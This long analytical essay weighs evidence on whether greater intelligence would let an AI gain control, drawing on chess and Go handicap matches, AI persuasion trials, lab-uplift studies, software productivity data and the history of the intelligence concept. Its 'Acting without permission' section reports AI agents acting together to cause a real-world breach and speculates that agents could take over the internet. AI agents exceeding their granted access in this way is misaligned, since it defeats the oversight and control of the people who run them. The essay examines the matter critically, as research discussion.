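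Superforecasters predicted much better than most people can, although they were ordinary participants without special knowledge of most of the subjects. Sotala observes that human mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is limited. He expects a machine with a larger working memory to do better. He also argues that the size of the birth canal and the energy needs of the brain limit human intelligence, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the returns to greater intelligence flattened out exactly at those limits.

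This argument makes it likely that minds could be more intelligent than ours, though it doesn't show by how much. The forecasters' success also has a limit, because in an earlier study experts predicted long-term political events no better than newspaper readers did. In his preprint, Sotala concluded that a takeover within days or weeks remained plausible. In the abstract of his revised manuscript, he claims only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, which the research on experts supports much better.

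### Nations and conquerors

Studies of individuals may miss benefits that able people bring to everyone around them. The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a nation's average test score matters much more than a person's own score. The idea is reasonable, but the national figures are disputed. Some come from small or unrepresentative samples, and compilers estimated others from neighbouring countries. Wealth also raises scores by paying for schools and better food. These comparisons therefore can't show much about how far intelligence causes national success.

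The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that small groups with modest advantages have taken control of very large populations. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized a series of ports around the Indian Ocean and gave Portugal control over much of the ocean's trade.

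Historians such as Matthew Restall attribute much of the Spanish success in the Americas to disease and local allies. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor and a large part of the population. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war, which an earlier epidemic may have helped to start.

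Albuquerque is Kokotajlo's best case, because the people he attacked had already lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese. But Albuquerque also had local allies, and his powerful ships let him hold ports without governing the land behind them. The argument also depends on which expeditions we count. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four lived to reach Mexico.

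The conquests show that the side with far more people and wealth can lose, and that newcomers can gain power by exploiting existing quarrels, as an AI might. But we have no reason to think that Cortés was more intelligent than the Aztec leaders. He had steel, horses, and knowledge of earlier Spanish conquests in the Caribbean. So his victory is a precedent for a takeover by a small group, but it isn't evidence that intelligence decided the outcome.

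### Beyond the human range

No human sample reaches the levels of ability that people disagree about. The cutoff for the most selective group of precocious children was about 3.7 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, the ablest of eight billion people would be at about 6.3, and no study of humans could go higher. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a machine to be twenty standard deviations above average. People differ little in the speed of their neurons, and none can make a thousand copies of themselves. The human data would look the same whether the returns to intelligence flatten out just above the ablest person or stay steep far beyond.

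## Controlled experiments on what greater skill can achieve

Chess and Go programs already play their own games far better than any human. Organisers can start a program with fewer pieces and see how far its skill makes up for the loss. Outside games, researchers have run trials in which AI systems tried to change people's minds or helped beginners with laboratory work.

### What a chess rating measures

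The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that most chess players use. It turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, in which a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player with a lead of *d* points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

With equal ratings, this comes to 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, but the score cannot exceed 1, so a player who is already 800 points ahead can gain only about 0.01 from further skill.

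The formula also assumes that players can be ranked on a single scale. If Ann is rated 200 points above Ben, and Ben 200 above Carl, then Ann and Ben should each score 0.76 against the player just below them, and Ann should score 0.91 against Carl. This doesn't have to be true, since in rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper.

### Is anyone simply better at chess?

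In a parable from November 2025, Yudkowsky defends the idea that skill is real and that people can mostly be ranked by it. Mr Humman, a small-town chess player, believes he has reached the "top tier", where nobody is better than anybody else. He says that different players are good at different tactics, and that no single number can sum that up. When an International Master called Mr Assi visits the town, Humman puts his own chances against him at 40%. Masters like Assi have a rating of at least 2400, so by Elo's formula Humman would need a rating of about 2330 to have that chance, and his is far lower. Assi beats him while playing two other people and editing an essay. Humman then offers to become Assi's partner, so that each can make up for the other's weaknesses.

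A neighbour called Tessa tells Humman that ratings work because a person who is better at one tactic is usually better at the others too, and that they don't require a number inside anyone's head. In most positions, the likely moves of Mr Neumann, the town's best player, would be better than Humman's. In their partnership, Assi would need longer to explain a position to Humman than to solve it himself.

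The parable is aimed at the argument, much like Kelly's about squirrels, that a machine can't be better than us overall because every mind has its own strengths. It is convincing about chess, but whether it applies elsewhere depends on how often those who are better in one respect are also better in others.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, looked for exceptions to the ordering in games, specifically cycles, where strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof relies on each player being able to send the other at least 1,000 bits of information through early moves, before the game is decided. This is enough to announce which of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbered strategies the player is following. Each strategy can include a list of the numbers it should beat and the numbers it should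 lose to on purpose, so any pattern of results is possible. Even in noughts and crosses, players can send about 5.58 bits, enough for 47 such strategies.

No sensible person plays like this. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that cycles are rare among the very worst strategies, extremely common in the middle, and rare again near perfect play, which gives the game the shape of a spinning top. Data from nine games fitted this pattern. Humman is therefore partly right about middling players, whose styles do counter one another, but less right about stronger ones. A perfect player can't be part of a cycle, because nothing beats it.

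Real programs are not perfect, however. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that people found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game DOTA 2. The study also concerns games that people find interesting, which it explains by the fact that players improve with practice. We have no similar reason to expect politics or business to be shaped like a spinning top. Yudkowsky has Assi make a related concession, that one person can be "just better" in the small universe of chess, although Humman surely knows many things about the wider world that Assi does not.

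### What a missing piece is worth

Extra skill doesn't help against a careful player of noughts and crosses. In chess, a program can be so much stronger than its opponent that an even game no longer measures its skill. A handicap that gives the weaker side more material makes the game competitive again.

The open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero has special versions that play with pieces missing. They have played over a million games online, mostly against people with only a few minutes to think. The table shows some results against strong players. The times listed are what the human had for the whole game, plus extra seconds for each move.

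| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Human's time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | 3 min + 2 s | 6 wins, 4 draws |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Longer limits | 3 draws, 1 loss |
| Queen, in exchange for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | Lost 14–20 |

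The first result is the most impressive. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event held in November 2025. For decades, people had assumed that a master with an extra rook and plenty of time would beat any machine. The players competed for prize money, mostly on real boards, while Leela moved at the speed of a fast game. In every game a human won, the human's accuracy was at least 97%, as measured by another program. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something, and the people who won found ways to simplify them.

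Nakamura is one of the strongest players in the world at fast chess. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions of Leela on his home computers, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had already lost 14–2 when Leela gave up only a knight. Kaufman adds that Nakamura expected the extra rook to help him more than it did.

Human players did much better against the program when they had more time to think. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the grandmaster Awonder Liang didn't win any of his ten fastest games, but he avoided defeat in all four slower ones. Another grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, won an eight-game match at knight odds in January 2025 with much longer to think. The Leela Chess Zero team calculated that, without a rook, the program played at a rating of 2909 in fast games against top grandmasters and 2321 in the slow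 games in Jerusalem. The true difference is probably smaller, because many of the players in Jerusalem were in their teens or early twenties and may have been better than their ratings suggested.

The team estimates that, with long time limits, a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. If the best programs' ratings of over 3600 are comparable with human ones, a knight offsets a lead of about 1,000 rating points, which would otherwise give the program an expected score of 99.7%. This is only a rough comparison, but it shows that a modest amount of material can offset a very large lead in skill when the opponent is also very good. Against an ordinary club player, the same skill would make up for much more material.

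### A two-stone lead in Go

Go players give a handicap by letting the weaker side place extra stones at the start. In July 2026, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against the program KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move. He said that people can't beat AI in an even game, as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

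KataGo won the first game. Its second move was so unusual that Shin thought it might have lost the program a point, but it made a month of his preparation useless. Shin won the next two games by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). But three games is a small sample, and Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

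He won the second game partly by making it simpler. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. The human winners in Jerusalem did something similar. A side that starts with more resources can sometimes create situations where its opponent's greater skill matters less.

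Shin also thought that KataGo was "too perfect", because it didn't take desperate risks when it was behind. Leela became much better at knight odds after its developers trained a network specifically for handicap games. A program that excels at even games may still have to learn how to win from a bad position.

### What games leave out

Patel's complaint that games reward strategic reasoning by design applies well to chess and Go. Both players see the whole board and know every rule, and a game lasts a few hours at most. Neither side can recruit allies, refuse to play on, or change what counts as winning.

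The queen-for-knight contest shows how much the rules can matter. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games. Most players had three minutes and no extra time, and after 300 games Leela had scored over 86% against the strongest of them. Kaufman, who plays much worse than Leela but set the conditions for everyone, then allowed an extra second for each move. Xiong won the prize several days later.

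Fixed rules prevent an able agent from doing things it might do elsewhere, such as looking for information its opponent doesn't have or persuading the organiser to change the time limit. But they don't always favour the weaker side, so we can't treat the handicap results as either an upper or a lower limit on what skill could achieve outside a game.

### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is closer to the kind of ability that might bring power. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Software assigned each of them at random to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chat with an AI about something unrelated. The researchers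 didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person. These are the average changes in agreement, compared with the unrelated chat:

| Persuader | Change on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

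The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best of them could win £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

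The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Groups that made more claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

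This looks more like Bostrom's speed superintelligence than his quality superintelligence. Speed is also the one advantage Mr Humman was willing to grant Mr Assi. But a better persuader may have little chance to stand out in a few short messages, so the result with the slowed-down AI doesn't show that the models and debaters argue equally well in general.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by 21p. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the same charity.

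When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

The trials are strong evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people by text, but the participants had agreed to take part and had little to lose. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is very different from handing over a password or disobeying an employer. Someone who wants control also has to keep people's cooperation while rivals try to win them over, and the experiments involved no rivals.

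An AI could hold millions of conversations, and a shift of two points might decide a close election. But the AI would still have to reach the voters, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is. They also note that companies could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models argue for. In that case, the AI's skill would give power to the people who control it.

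### Help in the laboratory

Laboratory work requires practice with equipment as well as knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI could help novices do this work. Some of the 153 participants could use language models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the others.

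If the two groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. A trial with so few successes would usually miss even a doubling of the success rate. The result therefore counts against a very large benefit from the models, but a moderate benefit remains possible.

Novices gained more when they could do the whole task on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models increased their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although they did no better on one of the benchmarks. The two studies used different tasks, so we can't be sure that the physical work explains the difference, but it's plausible because written advice can supply missing knowledge more easily than manual skill.

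Both studies measured how much AI helped people, not what an AI could do by itself. A novice may ask the wrong question or misunderstand a good answer. An AI working with skilled technicians might avoid those problems, but it would still need the technicians and their equipment. The models in the laboratory trial are also more than a year old, and newer ones may be more useful.

### Testing intelligence against other resources

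We should expect better decision-making to help less when a task depends more on other things. Chess rewards cognitive ability so much because a player only chooses moves. In the persuasion trials, reasoning mattered, but so did writing speed and the listener's willingness to change. In the laboratory, success also depended on physical work that the language models couldn't do.

To test the view that intelligence is decisive, researchers would have to vary ability and resources separately. They could run a simulated economy many times with AI agents of different abilities, give the more capable agents less money or fewer allies, and find the handicap at which the more and less capable agents do equally well. If each new generation of models could overcome a larger handicap than the last, that would be evidence that greater intelligence keeps bringing large gains over the range tested.

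The economy would have to be much less constrained than chess, with people free to refuse a deal, change the rules, join forces, and use AI systems of their own. The experiment should also last long enough for early mistakes to matter, and measure both who made the most money and who can still control whom at the end.

Nobody has a superintelligence to test. If someone built one, a realistic test would give it access to real money, computers and people, which could be dangerous. A safer test would withhold much of that access, but the experiment would also need to find out how much of it a superintelligence could gain on its own.

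## What AI systems in use achieve, and what holds them back

People now use AI systems to write software, treat patients and do research, where success depends on colleagues, customers and laboratories as well as on good thinking. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares intelligence to labour or land in economics, where more of one thing helps until something else runs short. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. If his hypothesis is right, AI should speed up the thinking in a project much more than the project as a whole.

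### What intelligence needs

Amodei imagines an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing a laboratory. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He doesn't think this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would transform the world within days, but he also rejects the idea that it would add very little. He expects five things to limit it:

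- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, like the pinball table, so extra computing power hardly helps anyone to predict them.
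- **Human constraints.** The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy.

Most of these limits come from a shortage of *complementary factors*, the things that intelligence needs to have effects. Kelly and others had already described several of these limits, and Amodei adds that many weaken over time. Researchers might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator, or help a government simplify its clinical trials. Amodei therefore expects these shortages to severely limit what intelligence can do at first. He expects intelligence to get around most of them later, though never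 around physical laws.

Amodei's main example is biology. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that cleverer scientists could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters. Many also come years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, though he is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years into one.

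The CRISPR story is reasonable evidence that someone could have had the idea sooner. But biologists in the 1980s knew thousands of odd facts about bacteria and couldn't tell which would matter. Some of the 25 years were also spent on experiments that revealed what CRISPR does. Scientists who make repeated discoveries may also have better laboratories.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. This is partly because weaker effects take more patients to detect. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the effective mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. A stronger effect helps less with a drug against ageing, unless researchers find the reliable early signs of success that Amodei hopes for.

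### Instant thought and slow experiments

The shopping trip that Yudkowsky and Soares describe follows a general rule. Suppose that a project takes ten years, with eight years of thinking and two of waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/*s*)

times as fast. Thinking ten times as fast makes the project about 3.6 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times as fast makes it 4.8 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast thought, the project still takes two years, so the gain can't exceed a factor of five. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

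The limit is higher if, as they also argue, a better thinker needs fewer experiments. Suppose the two years consist of eight three-month experiments, run one after another. A machine that needed only two of them and took no time to think would finish in six months, which is twenty times as fast. Amodei similarly suggests that an AI could learn more from a first round of experiments and make the second round narrower. He also thinks many discoveries don't depend on one another, so laboratories could pursue them at the same time.

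How much this helps depends on how many experiments must be done in sequence, which varies between fields. Researchers also don't know beforehand which experiments they can skip. In the ten-year example, Amodei's tenfold gain would require thinking to take no time and waiting to be cut in half.

Newman, writing on Second Thoughts, uses a puzzle to show how a better plan saves steps. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour each, while a fly goes back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour. You can find how far the fly travels by adding up an infinite series of shorter and shorter trips, but it is quicker to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Even so, Newman thinks a million Einsteins on one project would spend much of their time on routine tasks or waiting for results.

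He also noticed that computers were vastly better than people at multiplication, clearly better at chess, and worse at large software projects. He wondered whether this pattern was temporary or whether more open-ended problems leave less room for anyone to excel. AI systems have since become much better at software, so at least part of it was temporary.

### How quickly people adopt it

*AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan's slides on a 2025 essay he wrote with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, divides the spread of a technology into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor, which a few people try. People and organisations adapt to what the products make possible only later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

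One reason they give is caution. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether an offender will commit another crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They also mention a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Developers also gather experience more slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers had to make each version safe before they could put more cars on the road.

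AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and replies to these arguments. In 2025, the group's forecasters expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. They argue that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. They also argue that driving can't require decades of experience, because teenagers learn it in a few months.

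The figure for doctors shows that AI can spread quickly as an adviser, but a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion still makes the decision. The comparison with teenagers is a good answer to the claim about learning, but not to concerns about safety. Suppose human drivers kill someone once every 100 million miles. Even if a car learned to drive in a day, it would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before its makers could be 95% confident it was at least as safe. A simulator could replace some of those miles, but only if people had good reason to trust it.

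AI Futures Project also argues that the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It says AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so caution in hospitals won't delay them. Another critic, oliviahelens, accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. Both replies make it more important to look at what happens in organisations that adopt AI eagerly.

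### A company that set out to double its output

Software developers don't have to wait for results from cells or patients, so they should benefit from AI more than most people. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. He would judge them by the number of pull requests they merged, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before they become part of the product. The company did not limit how much AI its staff could use.

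*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026.

AI didn't necessarily cause all of that increase, because other things at the company changed too. Developers had started using AI at different times, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting. They subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI, and most of the remaining gain came with further use.

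Even this figure is uncertain. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the most productive ones may have used it more because they had more to do. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of about 14% and 18%, compared with 42% in the simplest model, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They also found little sign that developers had split their work to raise the count, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, though more code isn't necessarily more useful.

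The shortage that appeared was one of human attention. Here are some of the changes between early 2025 and April 2026:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers who reviewed them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

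Amodei had predicted that as long as AI does only 90% of a job better than people, the other 10% will make people more valuable. Here the company reduced the remaining human part by letting AI systems check AI-written work. This fits his idea that intelligence can be used to get around its limits, but it required managers to accept less human checking. Developers undid changes no more often than before, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but the researchers had no measure of slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

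Between July 2025 and April 2026, the developers' average monthly bill for the main coding tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 each, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. By this measure, the extra spending brought much less per dollar than the original spending, although developers may also have given the tool harder work.

Knowing how output changed when the models got smarter would help us estimate the returns to intelligence. He and colleagues looked for a jump in output after each of the three major model releases during their study. They also tested an invented release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, and found an effect just as large. So they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing AI use across the company.

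The gains also varied with the age of the code. Developers who adopted AI produced about 44% more in parts of the codebase dating from 2022 or later, but only 12% more in older parts, where the increase might be due to chance. The researchers consider the company unusually favourable to AI and treat its results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

### From code to finished software

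A company can write more code without releasing much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Amdahl's law offers a rough explanation. If AI makes some of the work 2.8 times as fast and the whole process becomes 1.3 times as fast, the accelerated work must have taken about 36% of the original time. Developers might spend the rest deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing that it is ready. The 36% figure is only illustrative, because it uses the top of the range, a 180% increase, and each release may now contain more. The downloads suggest another limit, which is the time people have to try new software.

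### Research on AI itself

AI companies have more reason than anyone to remove such delays. In 2024 Amodei thought AI would probably help build better AI and would keep getting smarter quickly. But he expected this to matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would limit what the smarter AI achieved. In the forum discussion *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, a reader objected that his forecast seems to assume AI will stay only a bit smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years, and saw no argument for progress stopping there. This criticism is fair, because if AI became much more capable during those years, it might also become much better at reducing the number of experiments needed.

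By September 2026 Amodei was more alarmed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He wanted companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

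This doesn't mean Amodei has given up his earlier hypothesis. Research on AI happens mostly on computers and needs fewer complementary factors than medicine. In September he still thought AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, the same period he gave in 2024 for progress after powerful AI arrived. He also still sees people as a limit. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

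In the same essay, he says that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. In a September 2026 system card, a document that describes tests of a new model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its research pace. Both can be true because even if coding took no time, research would become twice as fast only if coding had previously taken at least half of the research time. Research could also have become "drastically faster" without quite doubling its pace.

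A loop in which AI builds better AI would also have slow parts. If a new generation of models takes ten months to build, including two months for a final training run, instant thinking would shorten the cycle to two months. To shorten it further, the AI would have to find a quicker way to train models, or its owner would have to buy more computers. Progress could still be rapid, because each improvement might help the AI find quicker ways to train models, but it would depend more on how much further each improvement could shorten the slowest step.

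### Exam questions and open problems

Mathematics doesn't usually require waiting for experiments, so complementary factors explain less of what AI fails to do there. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part. Epoch also gave Astra a fixed budget to work on 68 unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved two.

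Test questions have answers that somebody already knows, while an open problem is one that everyone who has tried it has failed to solve. Most mathematicians would be pleased to solve two open problems, so the result doesn't show that people are better than Astra at research. A larger budget or a later model could also produce many more solutions. But a score close to 100% on questions with known answers is a poor guide to how many new results a system will find. Once a system scores that high, the test also can't show whether its successor is slightly better or vastly better.

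This gap differs from the one that Demirer and colleagues found. The developers in that study produced more code but needed other things to turn it into releases. Astra lacked either the ability to find most of the proofs or enough computation to do so within its budget, so more intelligence might be what was missing.

### Who discovered the enzyme?

In laboratory science, it can be hard to tell how much an AI contributed. In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

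If the group's account is right, Claude had access to data that people had spent four years collecting, so the discovery is poor evidence that AI can do without laboratory work. It may be decent evidence that AI can get more out of laboratory work already done. Claude may still have contributed something important, since noticing what other people's data imply is one of the main ways Amodei expects AI to help biology. To measure the contribution, we would need to know whether the group would have reached the same conclusion without Claude, and if so, how much later.

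### Acting without permission

Amodei's list of human constraints assumes an AI that respects them. He says an aligned AI, one that wants what its developers intend, would not want to break laws or harm people. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on constraints that don't depend on what the AI wants. On their site AI as Normal Technology, they write that many limits on AI systems' power are, and should be, external to the systems. They predict that people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that more and more jobs will consist of working with AI and controlling it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

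There is already some evidence that external limits can fail. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many ordinary-seeming AI agents had acted together in July and caused a serious real-world breach. Amodei says the breach hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

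The breach is strong evidence against the assumption that AI systems will have only the access people choose to give them. It is weaker evidence that superior intelligence would win control, because the agents also benefited from their numbers and cooperation. Breaking into a system is also much easier than keeping control of it once its owners have noticed, and the agents depended on other people's computers, which the owners could switch off.

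## How the belief took shape, from intelligence testing to the AI companies

Long before anyone could measure what AI systems achieve, some writers concluded that superior intelligence would decide the future. Their essays and mailing-list posts show how the idea passed from one writer to another. An influence counts as documented if the later author names the earlier one, or if records show that the two were in touch. If two authors merely say similar things, the later one may have had the idea independently.

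### Intelligence as a single number

Anyone who believes that a big enough lead in intelligence settles who is in control must think of intelligence as something an agent can have more or less of. Psychologists made this way of thinking common. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton graded men's natural ability on a bell curve and counted about one in 4,000 as eminent. He had no test of ability, so he judged it by reputation and took famous judges, commanders and scientists to be the ablest men. This made the link between ability and success true by assumption, much as Patel's definition did for Stalin.

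In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He explained this with a general factor, *g*, that contributes to every test. In the simplest version of his model, each test has a *loading*, which is its correlation with *g*. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings. If classics has a loading of 0.9, mathematics 0.8 and music 0.6, then classics and mathematics correlate at 0.72, and mathematics and music at 0.48.

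Spearman could therefore summarize a table of correlations with one number for each subject, and rank the pupils by a single score. But Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern appears if each test draws on a large sample of many small, independent abilities, because the samples overlap, so the correlations don't prove that a mind contains one general power.

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first widely used intelligence test in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help. Other psychologists turned the results into an intelligence quotient, or IQ, by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplying by 100. A ten-year-old who performs like a typical twelve-year-old scores 120. During the First World War, the US Army tested about 1.7 million men.

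The clearest documented link from this tradition to AI theory is Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper. Before writing their formula, they collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists, including David Wechsler, who designed some of the best-known IQ tests. Wechsler described intelligence as the capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with one's environment. Legg and Hutter looked for what the definitions had in common and arrived at the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Their formula gives a single score, as an IQ test does, but the score doesn't depend on comparison with other people.

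### Von Neumann, Turing and Good

In a 1958 tribute to his friend John von Neumann, who had died the year before, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept accelerating and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human life could not go on as before. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a definite value, as 1/*x* does when *x* is zero.

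The remark is a paraphrase from memory, and it doesn't mention intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, quotes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that made the term famous. But he adds that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not of minds better than ours. So von Neumann is a documented source for Vinge's account of the singularity, but not for the view that intelligence is decisive.

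Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, found a similar prediction from half a century earlier. The historian Henry Adams saw that coal output kept doubling, inferred a general law of acceleration, and extended it to thought. He expected progress to become almost vertical by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini note that most accounts of the singularity movement overlook him, so the similarity doesn't show that he influenced it.

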